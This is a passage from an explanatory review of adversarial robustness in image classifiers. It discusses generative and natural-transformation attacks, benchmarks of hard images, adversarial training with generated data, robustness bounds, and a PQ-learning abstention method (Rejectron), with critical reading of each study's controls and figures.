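Stronger filters also left more questions on which the original human annotators had disagreed. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), which describes the filtering method that Phang and colleagues adapted, reports that people also scored somewhat lower on a filtered language set, though their scores fell much less than any model's. So some of the difficulty comes from the questions themselves and some from the model used to filter them. These measurements were made on text, but the same arithmetic applies to photographs.

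### Generating images between two extremes

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) presents a newer method that generates hard images instead of collecting them. The images are meant to differ visibly from a test set without becoming sketches or cartoons. The method searches for them by editing captions and, unlike guided diffusion, needs no gradient from a classifier.

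1. Start from a plain caption, such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. Have a language model, GPT-6 Luna, write ten new versions. Each adds another object, changes how the dragonfly looks, or changes the setting.
3. Discard captions that a second language model finds implausible.
4. Generate one image from each remaining caption with SDXL, a diffusion model.
5. Discard images in which an object detector, Owl-ViT, finds no dragonfly.
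6. Show the rest to a ResNet-50 and pick the image with the highest loss.
7. Keep that image's caption and repeat from step 2, for up to three rounds.

In one example, the dragonfly ends up in front of a blurred pond, with tiny planets orbiting it, on a porcelain teacup.

The plausibility filter uses perplexity, which for a caption of n tokens (words or parts of words) is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

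where p is the probability that the language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The limit of 80 means that the tokens must have an average probability of at least 1 in 80, using the geometric mean. This measures how natural the wording is. A fluent sentence can still describe a scene that no camera has recorded, as the orbiting planets show.

Sivakumar and colleagues applied the method to five classification datasets and two visual question answering datasets. They report that accuracy fell by about 45% for classification and 23% for visual question answering. For visual question answering, a weaker vision-language model, Gemma 4 12B, replaced the ResNet-50 in step 6. In one comparison, four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after the first round, 49.5% after the second and 24.0% after the third.

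They also compared the generated images with ImageNet-A, using only the classes in ImageNet-A. The tested models averaged 27.13% on ImageNet-A and 22.62% on the generated images from round three. A ResNet-50 helped select both sets, so neither is a neutral sample. Most of the classifiers are several years old, and the average on ImageNet-A is far below the large Perception Encoder's 89.0%. The result is weak evidence about the best image classifiers available in 2026, though the models that answered questions about pictures were more recent.

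### The two controls in the Goldilocks study

The image generator's general style was not the main cause of the drop. Sivakumar and colleagues checked this by using SDXL to generate images from the unedited captions, and accuracy fell by no more than 1 point and sometimes rose. Without this control, which the original GAN attack lacked, they could not have told whether the drop came from the strange scenes or from differences between SDXL's images and photographs.

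The remaining drop could come from the edits or from choosing the worst ones. Three rounds of randomly chosen edits would help to separate these causes, but the study doesn't report such a run. It does compare images from the same source picture and the same round, and this comparison shows that the harm is not specific to one selecting model. In 569 cases where the edit added a hot-air balloon, the same image was hardest for all six classifiers that the researchers tried in step 6. Three other classifiers, not used in the selection, were 11.9 points less accurate on those images than on the alternatives. For edits that added a telephone booth, the gap was 9.4 points.

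A prediction that differs from an image's label may not always be an error. ImageNet has a class for balloons, so a classifier that outputs "balloon" for a picture of a dog under a large balloon has correctly identified part of the picture. ImageNet-A excludes photographs showing more than one class for this reason. In the Goldilocks images, adding another object lowered accuracy more than changing the main object's appearance or setting did.

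The second control is a human check of the labels. Seven respondents looked at 699 images, generated without the detector, and said whether each contained the labelled object, the model's answer, both or neither. The detector's output matched their judgments about the labelled object on 521 images. The detector wrongly rejected 99 images that contained the object and wrongly accepted 79 that did not.

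Sivakumar and colleagues summarise the result as 84%, but call it recall in one place and precision in another. Recall is the share of valid images that the detector accepts, and precision is the share of accepted images that are valid. Only precision describes the images that reach the classifiers. Based on the counts, 16% of accepted images lack the object if 84% is the precision, and about 13% do if it is the recall.

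Choosing the image with the highest loss could make invalid labels much more common, because a picture without a dragonfly would very likely have a high loss for "dragonfly". If 15% of accepted images are invalid and the ResNet-50 chooses among five, at least one of the five will be invalid in about 56% of cases (1 − 0.85⁵), and the search may well choose it. The study gives no separate rate of valid labels for the chosen images. The scores may also cover more than the chosen images, since the generated ImageNet set has about six images per source picture in round three. A human check found roughly 13% to 16% of labels invalid. At that rate, label errors seem too rare to explain the whole drop from 77% to 24%, but they could easily account for the gap of 4.5 points between the generated images and ImageNet-A, whose labels people had inspected.

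The fall in accuracy from round to round fits the covariate shift explanation. When Sivakumar and colleagues plotted the images using a network's internal features, each round's images were further from real photographs. But each round also adds another distraction, another selection by the ResNet-50 and another chance to lose the original object, and any of these could cause the fall in accuracy.

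### Changing the background, weather or material

The attack in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) edits a real photograph, so it fits the narrower definition of an unrestricted attack. The attacker sees only the target model's probabilities and may query the model at most 100 times per image.

In each round, a multimodal language model (one that also accepts images) proposes three edits in words: a new background, different weather, and a different material or colour. An image editor, FLUX.2, carries them out. For a photograph with true label y, the attack scores each result by

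J = (highest probability of any wrong class) − (probability of y)

The classifier is wrong when J is above zero. The attack then tells the language model which edit scored best, and the model generates similar edits. The attack also combines edits, such as fog with a new background, and keeps a combination only if it raises J.

The attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images, depending on which of eight ImageNet classifiers it targeted. Successful attacks took between 6 and 15 queries on average. Images made against a Swin transformer fooled ten other networks 36.7% to 62.3% of the time.

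No one checked these rates against human labels. The language model that proposes the edits also checks whether the result still shows the original object. Song, Go and Jung count an attack as a failure if the classifier predicts a class mentioned in the edit, which removes some false successes. But if a change of material makes an object hard to recognise and the language model accepts the image, the attack still counts as successful. The true success rate could be well below these figures, as with the diffusion attacks that lacked human labels.

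The researchers also reused each editing instruction that had worked for one photograph, applying it unchanged to 50 other photographs of the same class. Across 430 classes, this produced 21,500 test images without further search. The Swin transformer misclassified 36.7% of the images made with instructions found by attacking it, and ten other networks misclassified between 31.6% and 58.0%. The Swin transformer did no worse than most of the others, so the instructions were not very specific to it.

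Errors on these images are close to what the covariate shift explanation requires, because nobody chose the individual images for their effect on a classifier. But the error count includes photographs that the network would have misclassified before editing, and the study has no control in which the editor makes a harmless change.

A weaker version of the attack is a partial substitute. It used no structured guidance or feedback on earlier edits, and it did not combine edits. Both versions found their instructions on the Swin transformer. Across the eleven networks, the weaker version's instructions gave an average error of 31.1%, compared with 43.4% for the full attack. Any class for which an attack found no successful edit counted as zero errors, so the full attack may have scored higher partly because it found edits for more classes. Song, Go and Jung leave the cause of the vulnerabilities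 to future work.

### Easy questions for the strongest models

The largest current models answer questions about pictures in words and rarely get easy ones wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for the remaining failures with 544 questions, about 58% of which include an image. One question is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families of four. At least one of five models had to get the first question in each family wrong at least once in four tries. The other three questions are small variations on the first, and at least one of seven models had to get each variation wrong. Four people answered each first question, and Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three answered correctly. They then removed many more families after checking for ambiguous wording and wrong answers. People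 did not answer the variations, so that check is the only evidence that the variations are equally easy for people.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. A stricter score gives the chance that a model is right four times out of four on all four questions in a family. If cⱼ is the number of correct answers to question j out of six, a family's score is the product of

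C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

over its four questions, where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. One wrong answer in the family's 24 tries reduces the score from 100% to 33%. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time. If it had instead got each question either always right or always wrong, with the failures spread randomly over the families, the figure would have been about 91%. The measured score was 92.4%, so nearly all of its errors were on questions that it consistently got wrong. Across all 18 models, consistently missed questions explain roughly half of the shortfall, and answers that changed between tries explain the other half.

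These errors occur on questions similar to ones the models get right. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure included only one question that models failed on. Models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variation, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. Small camera movements in rendered scenes reveal a similar pattern of errors, although here the changes are in wording or in what the picture shows.

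A language model sorted the wrong answers and classified about 73% of them as problems with seeing the image. The two most common mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting. The visual questions were the easiest for people but the hardest for models.

The selection effect applies here too, but less strongly than in ImageNet-A. A question qualified if one model failed once, and the panel included a small, fast model. Companies released 16 of the 18 tested models, including the top five, after the questions were complete. But many belong to the same product lines as the panel models and may share their weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues say the test is not a uniform sample of everyday requests, so a score of 96% doesn't mean a model gets 4% of ordinary easy questions wrong.

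### When the training data are unknown

These tests can show whether a deployed model fails on inputs people find easy, whether the failure persists, and whether other models share it. They can compare models fairly if none of those models, or their close relatives, helped to choose the inputs. Identifying covariate shift as the cause requires information about P, the training distribution, which outsiders do not have for most large models.

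If a model fails on the dragonfly on the teacup, its training data may have contained no insects on crockery, making the picture unfamiliar. Or the data may have contained thousands of such pictures, and the model still learned to recognise dragonflies by the plants around them. The picture, label and wrong answer are the same in both cases. Only the ratio Q(x)/P(x) differs, and nobody can estimate it without access to P. Agreement among models doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the models may have trained on similar web data or learned the same misleading cue from different data.

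A high score on ImageNet-A is equally hard to interpret. A model that now scores 89% may be better at recognising objects in odd settings, or it may have trained on many more pictures like these. Its training data may include some of the same pictures, because the dataset has been public since 2019 and its photographs came from public websites.

Some older classifiers were trained only on ImageNet, whose contents researchers can inspect. Researchers could check whether these classifiers make more errors on images that are less similar to their nearest training images, using unselected images as a control. A more direct test is to change the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 images. Its accuracy on the other 20% stayed below 2%. If the network had failed because it had never seen one particular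 kind of picture, the added images should have helped. But they included only about 30 photographs per class, which were hard in many different ways, so the experiment may have been too small to show an effect.

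## Training on a wider range of images

The attempt to retrain a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A may have failed because it used too few images. Generative models can supply far more images and vary them systematically. If classifiers fail because their training data contained nothing like the attack images, training on a wider range of images should reduce errors, including errors under attacks the developers did not anticipate. Those attacks are the better test of this explanation, because most classifiers improve on whatever kind of image is added to their training data, regardless of what caused the original errors.

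### Coarse and fine changes with StyleGAN

StyleGAN gives an attacker much more control than the GAN that Song and colleagues used. It turns a latent code into a set of *style* values for each layer of the generator, and feeds random noise into each layer to add detail. In a model trained on bedroom images, the top layers determine the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers the furniture, and the bottom layers the colours and materials. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses this control in an attack.

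1. Generate an image from a random code.
2. Change the style values, the noise or both by a small step that makes the classifier's least likely class more probable.
3. Repeat until the classifier gives a wrong answer, usually after 2 to 10 steps.

The attack doesn't limit the change in pixels, so it is unrestricted in Song's sense. The labels were more reliable than in Song's attack. The majority vote of three workers matched the intended class for 98.7% of images with altered styles and 99.7% of those with altered noise. Workers judged 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered images to be real photographs, compared with 70.8% after style changes and 74.3% after noise changes, so the search made the images only slightly less realistic.

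In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), the same group trained classifiers on equal numbers of clean and attack images. They altered different groups of layers separately to vary the attack images, and left out any image that took more than ten steps to fool the classifier, because long searches tend to produce unrealistic pictures. On LSUN, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, accuracy on attack images rose from 0% to 78.4%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5%, whereas norm-bounded adversarial training usually lowers it. The original classifier's score of exactly 0% suggests that the attack images were a fixed set made against it. If so, the 78.4% doesn't show how the retrained classifier would do against a new search.

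The table gives each classifier's accuracy on LSUN in percent. The PGD attack is norm-bounded. The spatial attack moves pixels, the recolouring attack changes colours, and the perceptual attack limits the change in a network's internal features.

| Attack used in training | Clean | StyleGAN | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 89.5 | 78.4 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 |
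| PGD | 81.2 | 6.3 | 56.7 | 5.1 | 37.9 | 2.8 |
| Spatial | 76.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 66.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Recolouring | 88.6 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 60.7 | 1.7 |
| Perceptual | 72.4 | 18.3 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 30.1 |

Training on a single narrow attack gave little protection against most others. The classifier trained on StyleGAN images had the best result in the study, averaging 42.1% accuracy on the four attacks left out of its training. The classifier trained on perceptual attacks came second with 36.5%, averaged over a different set of attacks. On the three attacks that neither had seen, the StyleGAN-trained classifier averaged 46.5% and the other 43.0%. This smaller lead comes from higher accuracy on clean images, since the StyleGAN-trained classifier kept only about 52% of its correct answers under attack, compared with about 59% for the other.

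Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the benefit to the variety and realism of their images. They compare their classifier with other defences but not with a classifier trained on unaltered StyleGAN images, so the benefit could come from the extra images, the adversarial search or both. A test on ordinary images from a different dataset gives the covariate shift explanation little support. They trained a classifier to tell cars from cats on LSUN and tested it on ImageNet photographs. Adding attack images to the training data raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet and from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN. If the added images had mainly filled gaps in the training distribution, the gain should have been clearly larger on ImageNet.

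Training on images from Song's attack instead lowered clean accuracy, by 1.3 points on MNIST, 1.4 on SVHN and 1.1 on CelebA. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the drop to the images' distance from real ones. This is consistent with a plot of network features, in which Song's faces form a more separate group than Poursaeed's. Wrong labels are another possible cause, since workers rejected 9% to 16% of the images in Song's attacks on adversarially trained networks.

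### A bound on how far robustness can differ

Generated images can also help without any search for errors. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, studied when robustness learned on generated images carries over to real ones. They define a classifier's average robustness on a distribution D, written Rob(D), as the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently from the image's true class. For any classifier and any two distributions with the same class proportions, they prove that

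|Rob(D) − Rob(D̃)| ≤ W(D, D̃)

Here D is the real distribution and D̃ is the generated one. W is a transport distance that measures the average distance between a real image and its generated partner in the same class. The transport distance that describes norm-bounded attacks uses the longest distance instead of the average.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. If a real image is 0.3 from its generated partner, any error within 1 of the real image is within 1.3 of the partner. The distances from the two images to their nearest errors therefore differ by at most 0.3, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound. If W is 0.2, a classifier with an average robustness of 1 on generated images has an average robustness between 0.8 and 1.2 on real ones.

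The bound covers only average robustness. An average of 1 could mean that every image is at a distance of 1 from an error, or that half are at a distance of 2 and the classifier already gets the other half wrong. The bound also guarantees nothing once W is as large as the classifier's average robustness, as it usually is when an attacker makes large changes. It therefore applies mostly to norm-bounded attacks on two similar distributions.

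W is hard to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues trained a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbed both. As the attacker's norm bound grows, the network's accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls faster if the two distributions are close. Their measure, ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. They prove that W is at least four times ARC, so a large ARC shows that the distributions are far apart. The distributions may still be far apart when ARC is small.

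ARC correctly ranked seven generative models by the robust accuracy that training on their images produced. For each model, a ResNet-18 was adversarially trained on a million generated images and tested on real CIFAR-10 images. The ranks predicted by FID were wrong by 1.7 places on average. Images from a diffusion model had an ARC of 0.06 and led to a robust accuracy of 53.1%, while images from the worst GAN had an ARC of 1.55 and led to 32.4%.

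When no attacker had altered the images, even a small four-layer network could tell any of the seven sets from real photographs almost perfectly. By that standard, the diffusion images were a large covariate shift, with a ratio Q(x)/P(x) close to zero for nearly every real photograph. Yet the network trained only on them was more robust on real photographs than one trained on the 50,000 real training images, which scored 48.7%. So a shift can be easy for a network to detect without causing errors. Transport distance seems to matter more, at least for norm-bounded robustness.

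### Gains from generated training data

Sehwag and colleagues then mixed real and diffusion-generated images in equal numbers during adversarial training. The table gives accuracies in percent under norm-bounded L∞ attacks.

| Dataset | Clean, real only | Clean, mixed | Robust, real only | Robust, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 53.1 | 60.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.4 | 65.9 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
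| CelebA | 82.4 | 84.8 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 54.8 | 55.1 | 28.1 | 28.4 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is large. An earlier method that added real photographs reached 59.5%, so generated images were about as useful as real ones. They also raised the certified accuracy of a certified defence on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 66.2%. The gains on CIFAR-100 and CelebA shrink to between 1 and 2 points against stronger baselines, and the gain on ImageNet is negligible. Images from StyleGAN slightly lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, to 52.5%.

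These results are good evidence that a shortage of training images limits norm-bounded robustness, as Ding and colleagues' comparison of training and test images also suggested. They are weaker evidence that widening the distribution would help, because the diffusion model learned from the same photographs as the classifier and its images mostly fill in the space between them. A stop sign in an unfamiliar typeface would probably still be unfamiliar to a classifier trained on those images.

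### Attacks left out of training

A classifier's developers rarely know which attack it will face. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of eight attacks at one strength. They then tested networks on six attacks meant to be kept out of training. One was an L1 attack, which limits the total change in pixel values. The others warped the image, altered its JPEG compression, or added fog, snow or a textured pattern. All six attacks have a strength limit, but only the L1 attack limits pixel changes directly. Most of the evidence therefore concerns attacks that alter a real photograph but have no ordinary norm bound.

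For each attack, the score is

100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training on that attack)

A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its developers had known the attack in advance. The table shows results for increasing L∞ training bounds, on a scale of 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score, L∞ attack | Average score, six unseen attacks |
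|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, bound 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, bound 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, bound 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, bound 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate adversarial training tripled the score on unseen attacks. Beyond a bound of 8, stronger training improved robustness to L∞ attacks up to a point but reduced it against the others. Lower clean accuracy explains some of the decline. If the average score had fallen in proportion to clean accuracy, it would have dropped from 42.3 to about 35.7 instead of 31.8. The rest of the decline suggests that the networks became specialised in one kind of perturbation. Training with an L2 bound worked better, but its top score of 50.7 is about half the score possible with advance knowledge of each attack.

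Kang and colleagues also compared their attacks with random versions of the same effects. Random fog and snow barely affected the classifiers, while optimised versions caused confident errors. Optimisation made the snowflakes fainter, so light snow chosen by the attacker did more harm than heavy random snow. Unfamiliarity alone does not easily explain this, because heavy snow changes a photograph more. The arrangement of the snow also matters, and optimisation is good at finding harmful arrangements.

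Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) added eighteen new attacks to the benchmark in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*. The usual tests of norm-bounded robustness did not measure how well models handled these attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that other training strategies beat the standard robustness techniques, so the low scores in the first version partly reflect the defences available in 2019.

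### Robust models on shifted images

Developers usually measure norm-bounded robustness on test images from the same source as the training images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) standardised that measurement with a fixed set of strong attacks and analysed how robust models behave under distribution shift. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang et al., 2024) points out that the earlier analysis found a linear relationship using only three shifts on CIFAR-10 and 39 models with similar designs.

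*OODRobustBench* covers 706 robust models, 23 shifts in the images and six kinds of unforeseen attack. In this benchmark, distribution shift lowered robustness by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, 31% for those trained against L2 attacks, and 24% for ImageNet models. The relationship between robustness on original and shifted images was almost perfectly linear. A developer who improves robustness on the original images can therefore expect some improvement on shifted images, but few training methods have produced models that do much better under shift than this relationship predicts.

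Covariate shift clearly matters in this benchmark, since the same models do worse on shifted images under the same kind of attack. But the attacks also often succeed without the shift. On CIFAR-10, even Sehwag and colleagues' best L∞ model fails on about 40% of unshifted test images.

Training a model on mild versions of a shift may not protect it against slightly stronger ones. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained small networks on clean MNIST digits and digits with faint random noise, then tested them with stronger random noise, without an attacker. Among networks with ordinary training, the three best at a noise level of 0.32 averaged 77.8% accuracy at that level, 47.7% at 0.40 and 26.5% at 0.48. A larger network started higher, at 97.4%, but still fell to 54.8%. Adding more noise levels to the training data helped but did not solve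 the problem. Training on strong shifts sometimes protected against all milder ones, but sometimes made performance on them worse.

### Gains of one kind, losses of another

Training can improve one kind of robustness while harming another. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found that adversarial training increased reliance on misleading cues. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a similar trade-off between robustness to norm-bounded attacks and robustness to natural shifts among models of the same design. Pre-training on more data improved robustness to natural shifts, and adversarial training improved robustness to attacks.

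In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy with and without attacks while fine-tuning a transformer on new tasks. The transformer was pretrained on 14 million images, and the fine-tuning was not adversarial. On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, accuracy without attacks reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a very small L∞ attack (bound 1/255) peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. All seven fine-tuning methods tested showed the same rise and fall.

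Robustness to natural shifts behaved differently. As the transformer was fine-tuned on one style of image, such as clip art, its accuracy on other styles rose with its ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. If both kinds of failure came mainly from unfamiliar images, they should have risen and fallen together. The study attributes the norm-bounded errors to fragile patterns that help the model predict labels in the new data.

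Models fine-tuned on infographics or quick drawings averaged 73% and 72% on the other styles, compared with 64% for models fine-tuned on real photographs. The higher scores may not mean that unusual images are better for training, because each model was tested only on the styles left out of its own training. Only the models trained on infographics or drawings were tested on photographs, which may be easier to recognise than drawings.

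### An attacker who moves after training

Poursaeed and colleagues argue that a model must be trained on diverse examples to become robust to every realistic variation. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and Li (2018) write that adversarial examples lie outside the distribution shared by training and test images, and that an attacker can deliberately move an input away from that distribution. An attacker who does this after training ends can respond to whatever data the developers added.

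Suppose developers train a classifier on a distribution Q₁. An attacker studies it and finds a distribution Q₂ on which it fails. The developers add images from Q₂, and the attacker looks for Q₃. To end the sequence, the developers need the classifier with the lowest error on the worst distribution the attacker can choose:

min over f of [ max over Q of err(f, Q) ]

This is a minimax problem whose difficulty depends on which distributions the attacker may use. Under a norm bound, the attacker can change each image only slightly, and adversarial training generates new attack images at every step, so the classifier has already trained on attacks close to the strongest ones allowed. The CIFAR-10 gains from generated data remained when the classifiers were attacked after training, which shows that more data can help in this restricted version of the problem.

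Without a norm bound, whether retraining stops an attack depends on how much freedom the attack has. Retraining quickly stopped Song's attack, which uses a fixed generator, but thirty rounds did not stop Dunn and colleagues' retuned generators. A single round also failed in Madan and colleagues' two-box task. Lowering the error rate may also help less than expected, because the distance from a typical latent code to the nearest error can grow slowly as errors become rarer.

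Ge and colleagues' own defence adds randomness instead of new images, though it worked best when combined with adversarial training. During training, it replaces a fifth of the outputs of the network's first layer with random noise. This makes separately trained networks less alike, so an attacker who knows the method and the data, but not the final parameters, has more trouble predicting the network's errors. The defence raised ordinary CIFAR-10 error from 4.4% to 5.7%. Ge and colleagues thought it would be very difficult, with the understanding available at the time, to defend effectively against an attacker who also knows the parameters.

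The minimax argument does not prove that wider training must fail. A classifier with no errors would leave the attacker nothing to find, and each successful round might make the next search slower or push it towards images that people can't label. The thirty rounds with retuned GANs are the best evidence against wider training, but they used handwritten digits and a small classifier. A better test would be to train photograph classifiers on increasingly varied data, run a new generative attack against each one, and have people check the labels. A steady fall in the attacks' success rates would suggest that more varied data was making the classifiers more robust, but if the rates stayed high, developers would need another approach, such as letting the classifier abstain on inputs unlike its training data.

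## Letting the classifier abstain: guarantees and a contest

If an attacker can choose any distribution of test inputs, no learning algorithm can guarantee a low error. Suppose the only possible inputs are a and b, every training input is a with the label 0, and every test input is b. One rule that fits the training data gives b the label 0, and another gives it the label 1. The algorithm gets the same data whichever rule is true, so any fixed answer for b is wrong on every test input under one of the rules, and a random guess is wrong half the time. More copies of a would not help, nor would unlabelled copies of b. Ben-David and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2010, as Kalai and Kanade note in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021).

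In this example, a classifier that labels a and abstains on b makes no errors. But a classifier that abstains on every input also makes no errors, so a useful guarantee has to limit how often the classifier abstains on ordinary inputs.

Abstention alone is not enough against an attacker. An attacker who finds one error that the classifier accepts can submit it thousands of times, as in the test set attack. One copy may look like any other input, but a batch full of near-identical copies is suspicious. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the algorithm examine the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which ones to reject. Its guarantees hold however far a test input is from the training data, so they cover unrestricted attacks.

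### PQ learning

The method takes its name from the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The algorithm receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to label. Two rates describe the result:

- err_Q: the probability that an input drawn from Q is in S and h labels it wrongly
- rej_P: the probability that an input drawn from P is outside S

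An algorithm PQ-learns a class of rules if, for any P, any Q and any true rule in the class, err_Q + rej_P is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The data and running time it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε.

The definition does not limit how many inputs from Q the classifier may reject, because in the two-point example it has to reject all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues bound the rejection rate under Q separately, in two ways. It is at most rej_P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. If no input is more than Λ times as common under Q as under P, it is also at most Λ · rej_P. In the earlier example of indoor cats and outdoor dogs, the reversal makes some images nine times as common, so Λ is 9, and the total variation distance is 80%. If rej_P is 1%, the classifier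 rejects at most 81% of the test images by the first bound and at most 9% by the second.

### The algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues call their algorithm Rejectron. For rules that answer 0 or 1, it works as follows.

1. Choose a rule h from the class that fits all the training labels.
2. Among the other rules that fit all the training labels, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
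3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every possible input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label whatever remains.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

The error is low because the true rule is in the class and fits the training labels, so step 2 always includes it. When the algorithm stops, every such rule, including the true one, disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the test inputs. This argument doesn't depend on where the test inputs came from or who chose them.

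The algorithm also never rejects training inputs, because c and h agree on all of them. New inputs from P should therefore rarely be outside S, unless the class is so flexible that its rules can agree on the whole training set and still disagree on much of P. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule outputs 1 inside some interval on a line and 0 outside it. This class has VC dimension 2, because intervals can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one.

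Suppose the training inputs labelled 1 run from 3 to 5, and the nearest ones labelled 0 are at 2 and 7. The true interval must start between 2 and 3 and end between 5 and 7. The labels are uncertain only in those two gaps, so Rejectron can reject the gaps and be right everywhere else. If every training label is 0, a short interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. Rejectron then rejects only the gaps that contain more than a share ε of the test inputs. An attacker who resubmits one misclassified input many times pushes its gap above that share, so Rejectron rejects it.

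### The bounds, with numbers

For a class with VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

err_Q ≤ 2ε* and rej_P ≤ ε*, where ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For intervals, with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0442 and the last term is 0.0005, so ε* is about 0.045. With 95% confidence, the classifier mislabels at most 9% of inputs from Q and rejects at most 4.5% of inputs from P, whatever Q is.

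A linear classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values each, has a VC dimension of 3,073, so the same guarantee would need about 250 million labelled images and as many test images. The VC dimension of a modern neural network is usually far larger, so the formula gives no guarantee for these networks at realistic sample sizes.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, PQ learning can do no better than a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs, so better analysis can't improve the bound much for those classes. Halving the guaranteed rates therefore takes about four times as much labelled data. In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to d/n.

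A second version of the theorem covers an attacker who knows everything. Nature draws an ordinary test set from P. The attacker then sees the training data, the true rule, h and the algorithm's code, and replaces any number of the test inputs with anything at all. Rejectron chooses S last. The bound on both rates becomes

ε* = √(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n

In the interval example, this is about 2.7%, so the classifier mislabels at most that share of the attacker's batch and would reject at most that share of the original test set. These figures are lower than before, even though the attacker is stronger, because this version covers only the current batch, not future inputs.

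### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that some rule in the class is right about every input. Under that assumption, the covariate shift explanation is true almost by definition. With enough data, a rule that fits all the training labels has very low error under P, so a high error under attack must come from inputs that P rarely produces. The ResNet18 that Madan and colleagues attacked misclassified a quarter of random test images, so the theory doesn't cover its errors.

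A weaker guarantee is possible if the best rule makes some errors. If its error may be as high as η on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that both err_Q and rej_P are below √(η/8). For η = 1%, that limit is about 3.5%.

The algorithm also needs the test inputs in advance, as a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website that has to classify images as users upload them could still run such a detector over each day's images later and inspect the ones it rejects. A later check would not help a self-driving car approaching a stop sign, because the car has to act immediately.

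Rejections can also do harm. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. A classifier that abstained on those faces would still serve dark-skinned people badly. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse training data instead, or not using machine learning for the task.

In their experiment, they trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lowercase letters. The attacker then took one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 near copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 steps out of 256. Ordinary letters made up the other half of the test set. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain without seeing the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% on the attack set. The second figure is too high to be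 an average over the whole set, so it probably describes the attacker's half. A simplified version of their own method trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejected whatever clearly looked like a test input. It had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters.

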